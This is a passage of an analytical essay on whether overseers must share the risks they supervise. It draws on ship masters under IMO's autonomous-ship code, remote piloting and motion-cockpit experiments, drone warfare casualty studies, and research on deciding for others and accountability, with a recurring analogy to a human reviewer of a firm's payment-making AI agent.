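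Some evidence suggests that the captain's authority can change who survives. When the captain ordered women and children to go first, women's chances of survival relative to men's improved by 9.6 percentage points in the analysis that tested all the researchers' hypotheses together. But captains gave that order on only three of the 16 ships, and a simpler test found almost no effect. Elinder and Erixson point out that a captain who gives the order also commits himself to staying on board until the women and children are off.

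Shared fate is also limited because it gives a captain no more reason to take care when the ship carries more people. The average ship in the study carried 686 people. If all of them are equally likely to die, the captain's exposed share *s* of the expected loss of life is 1 ÷ 686, or about 0.0015. In the care model, where the whole harm was $1,000,000, an overseer with so small a share took no care at all. A captain still has a strong reason to avoid a reef, because that small share is the captain's own life. But the captain has only one life to lose whether the ship carries 20 passengers or 2,000, while the amount of care worth taking rises with the number of passengers. If captains are more careful with a full ship than with an empty one, the extra care must come from duty, conscience or the fear of a court.

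### A master on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has had to decide which parts of the master's role require someone on board. It adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in resolution MSC.595(111), with effect from 1 July 2026. The Code applies to cargo ships that can operate autonomously or under remote control, and it is not yet mandatory.

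Under the Code, every such ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work on the ship or at a remote operations centre. But if crew or other people are on board, the master should be too, "to ensure the safety of personnel and operations".

The only reason IMO gives does not mention what the master stands to lose. A defender of shared fate could reply that fear for one's own life is one way of ensuring safety, and the wording doesn't exclude that. But this is unlikely to be IMO's motive, because the rule lets masters go ashore when there is nobody on board to look after. A cargo ship with nobody on board can still sink a fishing boat or pollute a beach, and a master on board would have personal reasons to avoid a collision. If IMO wanted that incentive, it would want masters on those ships as well.

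Much of the Code concerns what a master or operator on shore needs in order to do the job:

- The master should have the means to intervene, should receive the ship's alerts at all times, and should approve the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it.
- Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control.
- The override should be simple, should work at once, and should not depend on the system that it overrides.
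- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment, and each handover should leave the new master enough time to get to know the ship's situation.
- Remote operators should not receive any task that they cannot perform safely from shore.

With these provisions, IMO has moved authority and accountability ashore and tried to move control there too. A remote master doesn't face the physical danger on board, and the Code adds no other personal risk to replace it. Leite Neves da Luz notes that the Code settles neither civil nor criminal liability. A remote master's potential losses therefore depend on employers, licensing authorities and national courts, and on older rules that often cap what a shipowner has to pay.

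Leite Neves da Luz worries less about a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems fairly to blame for a harm, than about what he calls a capability gap, in which a named person is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or equipment to control it. He wants IMO's planned trial period to include broken connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He argues that regulators may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from a count of voyages without casualties. IMO plans to begin work on a mandatory code in 2028 and bring it into force in January 2032, so there is time to collect such evidence.

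The reviewer at the importing firm has the same gap whenever a payment reaches the log too late to stop.

### The idea of shared fate in remote piloting

Some drone researchers blame crashes on the fact that operators, unlike a ship's master and pilot, are not exposed to the danger themselves. The idea is still current, and DRONELIFE (2026), a trade publication, described how drone pilots can fix on one screen and miss everything else, and said the "absence of shared fate" makes this worse.

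Robert Joslin, a professor of aeronautics, applied the argument to passenger aircraft in a 2021 magazine article (Joslin, in *Remote control*). Airlines may one day fly with one pilot on board and another on the ground, who would take over if the first collapsed. The pilot on the ground would then choose how much risk to accept, and would be the only person involved who was certain to survive. Joslin argues that remote pilots have felt disconnected from their aircraft and made needlessly risky manoeuvres. As evidence, he quotes American military drone crews during accidents, and they do sound remarkably casual.

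Those transcripts are weak evidence about motive. Joslin does not compare them with recordings from crewed aircraft, and military crews face their own pressures. One crew he quotes also says "we're not sure what the aircraft is doing". That is a complaint about missing information, and a pilot who cared a great deal about the aircraft could have made it too.

James Hing and Paul Oh, two engineers at Drexel University, proposed an early version of the hypothesis. Their paper appeared in a collection that Valavanis, Oh and Piegl (2008) introduced in *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. After talking to cognitive psychologists, Hing and Oh proposed that operators on the ground fly too aggressively because they do not share the drone's fate. They built a cockpit on a platform that would tilt and turn with the drone, so that its operator would feel as if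 on board. They had not yet tested it with pilots when they wrote the paper.

Hing and Oh also give an explanation that doesn't involve fear. Pilots on board feel the forces on the aircraft and ease off when those forces become too strong. A pilot on the ground doesn't get that warning, has a narrow camera view, and may have to wait for the aircraft to respond. Satellite signals to the Predator, a large military drone, could take seconds, and inexperienced pilots swung the aircraft back and forth by correcting too late. Telling them to imagine being on board would not shorten the delay.

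### What the motion experiments found

Moving cockpits can help separate the two explanations, because they change what operators feel without changing what they could lose. Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues ran such an experiment in about 2010, described in *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*. Volunteers sat in a cabin at the end of a large robot arm and flew a small four-rotor drone using the picture from its camera. They had to bring it to a target and hold it within a box three centimetres wide for three seconds. Each did this many times, with a real drone and with a simulated one. Four of the 16 volunteers could not do the task, which left 12.

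The cabin either tilted with the drone but three times as far, pushed the volunteer toward the target, or stayed still. The researchers measured how far, on average, the volunteers moved the control stick from its centre, and how long they took.

| Cabin movement | Stick movement, simulated drone | Stick movement, real drone | Time, simulated drone | Time, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilts with the drone | 0.085 | 0.131 | 60 seconds | 68 seconds |
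| Pushes towards the target | 0.109 | 0.147 | 67 seconds | 72 seconds |
| None | 0.110 | 0.151 | 45 seconds | 67 seconds |

When the cabin tilted with the drone, volunteers moved the stick 22% less than in the still cabin with a simulated drone and 13% less with a real one, though the second result only just reached statistical significance. The gentler flying was no more efficient, since volunteers took about 16 seconds longer with the simulated drone and no less time with the real one.

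A crash would have had no consequences for the volunteers in any of the three cabins, and software overrode their commands if the real drone came too close to a wall. Their risk was the same in all three, so it cannot explain why they flew more gently in one cabin than in another. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues borrow the term "shared fate" for the effect, but they attribute it to a better awareness of what the drone was doing. The results from the cabin that pushed volunteers towards the target support this explanation. That cabin also moved, but its motion did not show them how the drone was responding, and they flew no more gently in it than in the still one.

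One objection is that realistic motion may have made the volunteers feel endangered even though they knew they were safe. The researchers did not measure fear, so this remains possible. If so, feeling endangered can make people gentler at the controls even when they are safe, and an employer could create that feeling in someone who bears none of the risk.

Later results are mixed. *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* reported the benefit stated in its title, after a 2014 experiment that varied the strength of the motion in a simulated hovering task. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Motion-Cueing, Sound and Vibration Feedback on Driving Behavior*, tested remote driving of cars in a simulator, with 30 people at low speed and 22 in more demanding driving. Participants liked the combination of motion, sound and vibration best, but motion did not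 significantly improve their driving in the demanding test.

In *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), twenty people drove a real Toyota Prius round a closed track from the driver's seat, from a remote station with a moving platform, and from the same station with the platform switched off. A safety driver watched over them. The moving platform gave the remote drivers a better sense of the road surface but made no significant difference to their driving. Whether or not it moved, they reported a heavier workload and a poorer grasp of the situation than when they sat in the driver's seat.

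Those drivers left more room when passing an obstacle and stopped further short of a line when they were out of the car, whereas the shared fate hypothesis implies that they should have been bolder. Schippers and colleagues suggest that they were cautious because they lacked confidence, or that they could not judge distances well through the cameras. The experiment is a poor test of shared danger, though, because a driver on an empty track with a speed limit of 11 km/h has little to fear inside the car either. In a separate study, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues found that people driving remotely tended to go more slowly but turned the wheel further in a slalom and handled the car more roughly. Because they slowed down, their rough steering seems to reflect a lack of feel for the car rather than a lack of concern for it.

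None of these experiments changed what the operator stood to lose, so they don't measure how much having something to lose affects performance. They are still evidence against attributing every difference between pilots on board and pilots on the ground to shared fate. A direct test would take a bonus away from some remote pilots whenever they crashed, let the others keep theirs, give half of each group a moving cockpit, and compare all four combinations.

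### What else a person on board has

Being on board gives a master or pilot a personal stake in the ship's safety, along with information, time to act and the ability to help. The other three can matter a great deal even without a personal stake.

Lynch's *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025) points out that remote ship operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more heavily on technology. Similarly, according to Joslin, one of the main reasons the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objects to single-pilot airliners is that a colleague on the ground would not be fully aware of the situation. Joslin's own remedies are also largely about information, and he wants ground stations to reproduce vibration, engine noise and even the smell of smoke.

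Whether a remote operator can act in time depends on the connection. A study by MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, concluded that remote navigation on inland waterways was not yet safe without substantial safeguards. If the data link could fail completely and the vessel could not hold a safe position or course by itself, a competent operator had to remain in the wheelhouse to regain control in time. This reason for keeping an operator on board would apply even if the operator faced no personal danger. The Flight Safety Foundation similarly notes that aircraft crews on board know they can normally take back control and land if the automation fails.

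The ability to help matters most when there are passengers. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) simulated an emergency on an uncrewed river ferry in which somebody fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate and the ferry lost its connection to shore. An operator at a screen can call the rescue services and, while the connection lasts, speak to the passengers, but cannot pull anybody out of the water. IMO's rule therefore makes good sense, because it puts the master on board when there are people there who may need one.

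Nobody can board an AI agent that makes payments, but a firm can still ask which of these advantages its overseer has.

| What presence supplies | Master on board | Reviewer of the importing firm's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | May die if the ship sinks | May lose a bonus or a job |
| Information | Feels the ship's motion, hears the engine, smells smoke | Reads a log that may leave out the buyer's instruction |
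| Time to act | Can take over without a data link | Can stop a payment only if the bank has not yet sent it |
| Ability to help | Can fight a fire and launch the boats | Can warn the haulier, if the contractor allows it |

For this reviewer, the closest equivalent to a moving cockpit would be a screen that shows how each action affects other people. Beside the decision to withhold the haulier's payment, it might show that the invoice is due and that the haulier pays its drivers on Friday. Like the tilting cabin, the screen would change what the reviewer notices but not what the reviewer stands to lose.

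### When the person on board is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot was present, in control and fully exposed to the danger. The captain was also present and exposed, and he still had authority over the flight, but he had no control because he couldn't get into the cockpit.

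Exposure restrains only people who want to avoid the loss. This crash shows that it cannot be the only safeguard. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are extremely rare, however, so this one doesn't indicate how pilots usually behave or show that remote pilots would be safer overall. Joslin, who otherwise stresses the dangers of remote control, treats the crash as an exception, since somebody on the ground might have prevented it by disabling the controls on board and flying the aircraft remotely.

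An intruder could also use such a system to take control of an aircraft from a capable pilot. Under IMO's Code, which deals with the same problem, there should be a separate way to cut off a remote operations centre if an attacker gets into it. The ship should then enter a safe state chosen in advance, or someone should take control from another place, possibly the ship itself.

Having something to lose may also fail to restrain the person overseeing an importing firm's AI agent. Suppose the oven manufacturer had bribed the firm's buyer to steer the agent towards its products. The buyer would have decided that the money was worth risking a job and a reputation. A harsher penalty might deter the next buyer, but the firm can stop this payment only if a second person can see the order and freeze the deposit before it leaves the account.

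## Drone warfare: deciding from a safe distance

The volunteers in the moving cabins could at worst crash a small drone, but the crew of an armed drone can kill people thousands of miles away and drive home at the end of the shift. Critics have long argued that this safety makes killing too easy. Their argument treats several claims as one, because drones spare three groups of decision-makers from risk, and each group makes a different decision.

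| Decider | Decision | Loss that a drone removes | What moral hazard predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Whether to fire at a particular target | Death, injury or capture | Hasty or careless strikes |
| Political leaders | Whether to use force, and where | Blame and lost votes when soldiers die | More operations, for weaker reasons |
| Public | Whether to support the leaders | The deaths of fellow citizens | Support for wars that diplomacy could avoid |

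Even when aircraft had crews, only the crew was in physical danger if one went down. Soldiers' deaths affect leaders' careers, and they matter to the public because the dead belong to its own community. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe two losses over Bosnia in 1995 that show the difference a crew makes. The American pilot Scott O'Grady evaded capture for six days after losing his aircraft, and his rescue was a major media event. Far fewer people noticed when a Predator drone went down that August.

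None of the losses in the table falls on the people on the ground. Pilots are in danger from enemy fire and mechanical failure, and mistakenly striking a wedding party doesn't increase that danger. Danger to the crew can even make civilians less safe. Walsh and Schulzke point out that aircraft hit their targets less precisely when they fly higher to avoid ground fire. Like the tanker captain who shelters near the coast, a pilot who flies higher reduces their own risk by increasing the risk to others.

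### Is it wrong to kill without risk?

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that danger is part of what permits soldiers to kill. In his account, soldiers may kill even an enemy conscript who has done nothing wrong, because each side threatens the other and so both act in self-defence. The paradox is that an army should try to protect its soldiers, but it loses this justification if it removes all danger to them. Its work then resembles policing, and police may use force only against people who are guilty of something.

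Kahn's argument is about fairness, so it would apply even to a crew that took perfect care. It is less convincing when a crew is defending others. A drone crew that fires on fighters who have ambushed a patrol is protecting people in danger, even though the crew itself is safe.

Long-range killing is also much older than drones. Geographical Imaginations' *Eyes in the Skies*, a post on a blog about war and geography, notes that Pope Innocent II upheld a ban on using crossbows against Christians in 1139. It raises the question of what distance would be permissible if killing from 7,500 miles away is wrong. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, van der Linden (2016) opposes armed drones but finds most arguments against risk-free killing inadequate. His strongest objection is to the surveillance before a strike, which brings the crew too close to its target. A crew may observe a man for days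 as he goes about his life, and van der Linden thinks that killing someone after seeing him as a person, rather than as a threat, is wrong in itself.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remote weapons in *Moral Predators* (2010). His main principle is that nobody should order a person to take a potentially lethal risk that the task does not require. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a technician can, it is wrong to send the technician. Likewise, if a military action is just and a drone can carry it out equally well, the commander should keep the pilot out of danger. Strawser adds that a crew that isn't afraid for its life can wait, look again and let a doubtful target go.

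Both of his conditions matter. The principle covers only how a commander carries out a justified mission, so it does not protect against a leader who starts unjustified ones. A drone also may not do the job equally well.

The experience of soldiers without that safety gives some support to the point about patience. In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) discuss American troops in Iraq who killed civilians in what the military calls escalation-of-force incidents. Typically, a car approaches a checkpoint too fast and the soldiers have seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb. They could die if they hold fire, so the safest choice for them is to shoot. Civilian casualties dropped significantly after the American commander Peter Chiarelli made his forces study what had caused earlier incidents. The soldiers were still in danger, so a reduction in their own risk cannot explain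 the drop.

### Ten times the risk, or about the same

The best-known figure on drone crews comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military. He examined air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drones were about ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but caused close to the same number per incident. The military classified his study but published a summary, which Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes. In *Changing of the Guard* (2013), an article in the journal PRISM, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski wrote that drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but didn't say how much more likely.

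The two results are consistent because they measure different things. In a message reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explained that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. The first result therefore measures how often attacks harm civilians, and the second measures how many civilians are harmed when they do.

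As an illustration, suppose drones carried out 50 of every 1,000 attacks, since they accounted for 5% to 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 950 | 50 |
| Share that harm civilians | 2% | 20% |
| Incidents | 19 | 10 |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Total casualties | 76 | 40 |
| Casualties per engagement | 0.08 | 0.8 |

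In this example, a drone attack is ten times as dangerous to civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft, but crewed aircraft still cause most of the casualties. Lewis made the same point about his real data. He also warned that the figure came from one country at one time and might not hold elsewhere.

Lewis and Holewinski's explanation is that drone operators and analysts had little training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time away from missions, and commanders wanted more missions. This explanation is more ordinary than the one moral hazard suggests, that the crews were careless because they were safe.

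The two kinds of aircraft may also have done different work. A comment on the politics blog Duck of Minerva suggested that crewed aircraft might have been supporting troops already in a fight, while drones carried out "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour resembles that of militants. Signature strikes could produce more mistakes whichever aircraft carried them out. Another possible cause is the drones' satellite link. An earlier post on the same blog (2014) noted that drones carry the same targeting sensors and guided weapons as crewed aircraft, but that the link degrades the picture and delays commands, which can prevent a crew from calling off a strike at the last moment.

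The comparison is also a poor test of exposure because Lewis compared drone crews, who were in no danger, with jet crews, who were in fairly little. Jet crews high above Afghanistan could suffer a breakdown or come under fire, but they were much safer than soldiers on the ground.

Figures from Pakistan are more revealing because the drone crews were equally safe throughout. Lewis and Vavrichek used two databases of American strikes there. Before 2008, 64% of strikes killed civilians in one database and 70% in the other. The share was about a third in 2008 and 2009, and 13% or 14% from 2010. These counts rely heavily on press reports, and there were few strikes in the early years. Still, a drop this large means that something other than the crews' exposure to danger has a large effect on how often strikes kill civilians. Lewis and Vavrichek emphasise the whole process around a strike, including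 training, intelligence, inspection afterwards and learning from mistakes.

Troops on the ground had a similar experience. Lewis and Holewinski report that special operations forces in Afghanistan, who entered villages at night at great risk to themselves, were a small part of the force but caused a significant number of the civilian casualties between 2007 and 2009. After they adopted new tactics in early 2009, they harmed civilians much less often and carried out their missions more effectively.

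### Who saw what in Uruzgan

One attack shows that the people exposed to risk may not be the ones with the relevant knowledge. In February 2010, a Predator crew was watching vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, where American special forces were operating. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, the crew misread the behaviour of people in two vehicles and took them for Taliban fighters. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was hostile too. A military lawyer was following the video, and *Playing a blinder* describes a plan to have helicopters stop the vehicles and check what the passengers were doing. Before this could happen, two attack helicopters fired on the convoy, killing between 15 and 21 civilians.

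The helicopter crews were in more danger than anyone at the drone's controls, but they were relying on a judgement that people far away had made from a screen. The crews' closeness and the risk they faced did not protect the passengers, because neither gave the crews an independent way to check who was in the vehicles.

Distance also makes mistakes harder to discover afterwards. In July 2008, American aircraft struck a group of people walking to a wedding in the Deh Bala district, and a military spokesman denied that any civilians had been harmed. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, American forces recognised the error only after local people found and identified the bodies. The military later sent ground troops to inspect strike sites when it could, because they were far less likely than an overhead camera to miss civilian deaths. A pilot flying above the site would have needed those troops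 as much as a drone crew did. Finding such mistakes depends on somebody being present where the harm occurred, but that person need not have flown the aircraft.

### Distance from danger and closeness to the screen

Drone crews like to say that they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* argues that this closeness is part of the problem, because crews who watch over American troops for hours come to feel responsible for them and may then see a threat in anything that nearby Afghans do. The argument is based on one case, the Uruzgan attack, so it is plausible but untested. If it is right, video that brings a crew close to only one side can worsen their judgment even as it makes them care more.

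Studies of drone crews' health show that the work can harm them psychologically even though they are physically safe. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for age, previous mental health problems and similar differences, the two groups had mental health diagnoses and counselling at about the same rate. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. This was lower than the 10% to 18% they cited for troops returning from deployment, but the affected operators had these symptoms without having been in any danger. Long hours and rotating shifts also contribute to crews' stress, along with what they see.

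Distress of this kind is also a form of exposure. It can match the harm to other people in a way that the fear of being shot down does not, because a crew member who watches a child die suffers over that child. It is unknown whether this makes crews more careful. The studies measured health, not the quality of decisions, and a person may also cope by becoming numb. But people are exposed to this distress only if they see the result. The reviewer at the importing firm never learns that the haulier's drivers went unpaid, so does not feel even this distress.

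### A public with nothing to lose

John Kaag and Sarah Kreps made the best-known moral hazard argument about drones. As Walsh and Schulzke describe it, drones let a state use force without risking its own soldiers, so foreigners suffer most of the harm. Citizens and leaders may therefore come to support wars that are avoidable or unlikely to succeed.

Van der Linden sees drones as the latest stage of what the philosopher Cheyney Ryan calls "alienated war", in which a country fights without asking its citizens for sacrifice or commitment. Volunteer armies, private contractors and cruise missiles had already reduced what ordinary people gave up. President Obama did not ask Congress to authorise American participation in the 2011 intervention in Libya, which needed no ground troops. Van der Linden thinks this was partly because American soldiers were not at risk.

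Walsh and Schulzke tested the argument on the American public in survey experiments run by the polling company YouGov. They described possible military operations and varied whether the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to sending troops. Anyone who thinks an operation is justified has good reason to want fewer deaths from it, so this preference alone is not moral hazard.

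A further experiment varied whether there was a peaceful way to resolve the conflict, to test whether drones make people readier to attack when they could negotiate, as they should if drones create moral hazard. Drones did not have this effect. As the peaceful options changed, support for an attack stayed at roughly the same level whether it involved drones, piloted aircraft or troops. People also did not expect drones to be more successful. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics overstate the threat of moral hazard, at least with regard to the public's attitude to risk.

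This is the most direct test of the public's part in the argument, and it counts against Kaag and Kreps, but it has two weaknesses. First, the United States has a volunteer army, so most survey respondents would lose nothing personally if it sent ground troops. Their exposure is close to zero in every version of the question, and an experiment cannot detect much effect from such a small difference. Second, a survey prompts people to think about whether a war is worthwhile, whereas van der Linden worries that without American casualties they have fewer occasions to ask. The public could judge drone strikes sensibly in a survey and still ignore them for the rest of the year.

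### Leaders: easier to start, easier to stop

Leaders order the strikes, so their moral hazard could matter most. In Pakistan, for example, Walsh and Schulzke report that the United States had never launched more than four drone strikes a year before 2008. It launched about 36 in 2008 and about 122 in 2010. Combining those numbers with the lower estimates from Lewis and Vavrichek gives at most three strikes a year that killed civilians in the early period, and about 16 in 2010. The number of strikes that killed civilians had multiplied even though the average strike had become much less likely to kill one.

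Similarly, an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes per payment than a human buyer may still do more damage if the firm lets it make thirty times as many payments. Someone who reviews payments one at a time can't notice this, so the manager who decides how much work to give the agent has to consider the total damage.

A rise in drone strikes may have causes other than the pilots' safety. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci argues that drones may reduce a country's own casualties and also make war easier to wage, without the first causing the second. He says philosophers tend to merge these two claims. He cites a 2013 speech in which Obama defended drones by arguing that sending troops could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Di Nucci adds that host governments may accept drones more readily, that journalists find the strikes harder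 to cover, and that drone operations are exempt from some procedures that apply to other uses of force.

Di Nucci recognises that a public speech is weak evidence of why a president acts. But if his explanation is right, putting pilots back in danger would address the wrong cause. Open reporting, stricter procedures and having to answer questions would restrain leaders more, and these are all forms of accountability.

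A lower threshold for using force is also not always bad. Di Nucci discusses the philosophers Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who argue that fear of casualties stops countries from intervening when they should, citing President Clinton's decision to stay out of Rwanda. Such a country is too cautious, like the reviewer who freezes every unusual payment.

Leaders must also decide how to respond when an aircraft is lost, and they seem to show more restraint when it had no crew. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels and supply convoys that Turkey supported. Lin-Greenberg (2022) investigated whether the crew made the difference in *Wargame of Drones*.

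He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. Four teams learned that the plane was a drone, and three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

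All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games are too few for much statistical confidence, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, the probability that all three would be in the crewed games is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

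Anger explains part of the difference. Lin-Greenberg thinks it makes people more willing to accept risk. In the drone games, players joked about the drone, and one suggested sending Katunia the bill. In the crewed games, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies. But most of the discussion was about deterring the next attack and protecting America's reputation, so anger was probably not the main motive.

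The players were equally safe in both games. Risk to other people changed their decision and made it more dangerous for Katunian soldiers and anyone a wider war would affect. Having people at risk may therefore discourage a leader from sending an aircraft, but push them towards retaliation if it is lost.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make military operations more frequent and less likely to escalate. His 2022 war games tested only the claim about escalation. For the claim about frequency, he relied on other studies, in which presidents, officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. But in another game, he found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect little retaliation.

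### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings, according to *Newsweek* in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, so the cause remains in dispute.

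A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, slightly less time than the reviewer with three hundred proposals per shift has for each. Many people were working at once, so each target may have received much more time than that. It is unclear from the published accounts how carefully anyone checked the school. If those accounts are right about the causes, putting a pilot in danger over Minab would not have updated the intelligence or made anyone listen to the warnings.

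## Whether having something to lose improves judgement

The case for making overseers share the risks depends on the assumption that people who take more care oversee better. In the care model, this was true by assumption, since every unit of care lowered the chance of harm. Researchers have tested the assumption by varying whose money or health was at risk, and by making some participants answer for their decisions.

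### Deciding for other people

Experiments on deciding for others test the effect of exposure almost directly. One group chooses between a safe option and a gamble and keeps the result. Another group makes the same choice for a stranger, so its exposed share *s* is 0 instead of 1. If people are careful mainly to avoid their own losses, the second group should gamble more often.

Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu pooled such experiments in a 2020 review and meta-analysis. According to Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, they found an average *d* of 0.10, meaning people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals typically vary. This difference is tiny. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one deciding for somebody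 else would take the bigger risk about 53% of the time. In imagined decisions with high stakes, Polman and Wu found that people were clearly more cautious for others, with effects of 0.66 to 0.78.

Two other meta-analyses produced different averages. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found no overall shift. Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were slightly more cautious when deciding for others.

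| Meta-analysis | Overall shift | Where the shift was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Polman and Wu | 0.10 towards risk | 0.66 to 0.78 towards caution in imagined high-stakes decisions |
| Batteux and colleagues, 49 studies | None | 0.55 towards risk in personal relationships; 0.27 towards caution in medicine |
| Atanasov, 18 studies | 0.15 towards caution | 0.33 towards caution when the chooser could lose something |

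The averages depend on the mix of studies. Most of the relationship studies ask whether a friend should take a chance, such as approaching a possible partner, and people readily favour taking such risks for a friend. Overseers mostly have to prevent losses, and Atanasov found, as did Batteux and colleagues, that people are more cautious for others than for themselves when losses are possible. Moral hazard predicts the opposite.

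One exception is *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, a 2026 brain-imaging study in which people were more willing to risk financial harm to others than to themselves. Another is an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, which Batteux and colleagues discuss. People in that experiment also took more risk with somebody else's money, but the difference disappeared when they were accountable for their choices, which is the effect that sharing the loss is supposed to have.

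Most participants in this research are students or other members of the public, so Mayiwar ran four experiments on 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and leaders at a hospital and a local authority. Participants chose between safe and risky plans for pensions, layoffs or salaries, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others in risk taking, emotion or how carefully people said they had thought. In all four experiments, people made the well-known error of taking more risks when the same outcomes were described as losses rather than gains, even when they were choosing for themselves.

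The evidence is a weak test of exposure because Mayiwar's participants made imaginary choices, with no real pension at risk in either group, and nearly all the financial studies that Batteux and colleagues reviewed involved small sums. The experiments also measure appetite for risk rather than good judgement. Still, they give little reason to expect an overseer with nothing at stake to be reckless. As Mayiwar notes, the American Medical Association even tells doctors not to treat themselves or their families, which makes sense only if a large personal stake can make judgement worse.

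### Answering for results or for reasoning

Psychologists usually define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. This expectation is milder than sharing a loss, and experimenters can create it by telling participants that someone will interview them afterwards.

Having something to lose does not reliably improve judgement. Philip Tetlock, one of the main researchers on accountability, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think hardest when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to somebody whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how the decision was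 made than about a particular result.

If people know what their audience wants to hear, they can save effort by saying it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. The reviewer at the importing firm is in the same position if the contractor obviously wants payments cleared quickly.

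Researchers also distinguish between answering for results, called outcome accountability, and answering for how one decided, called process accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996 by asking people to judge the attitudes of others and say how sure they were. Those who had to explain their method gave better-calibrated answers: the probabilities they stated were closer to how often they were right. Answering for results gave people a reason to do well but didn't help them do it, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit.

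Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed similar experiments and found that process accountability worked better in most of them. For example, people were less likely to keep putting money into something that was failing, and they searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that people who answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly, while people who answer for their method know they will be safe if they can defend it.

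But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to ordinary workplaces. Participants in the laboratory rarely knew which methods the experimenter approved of, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees generally do know, and can follow an approved procedure even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to people accountable for their method. They usually promised these people an interview, while many of those accountable for results got only a bonus for being right.

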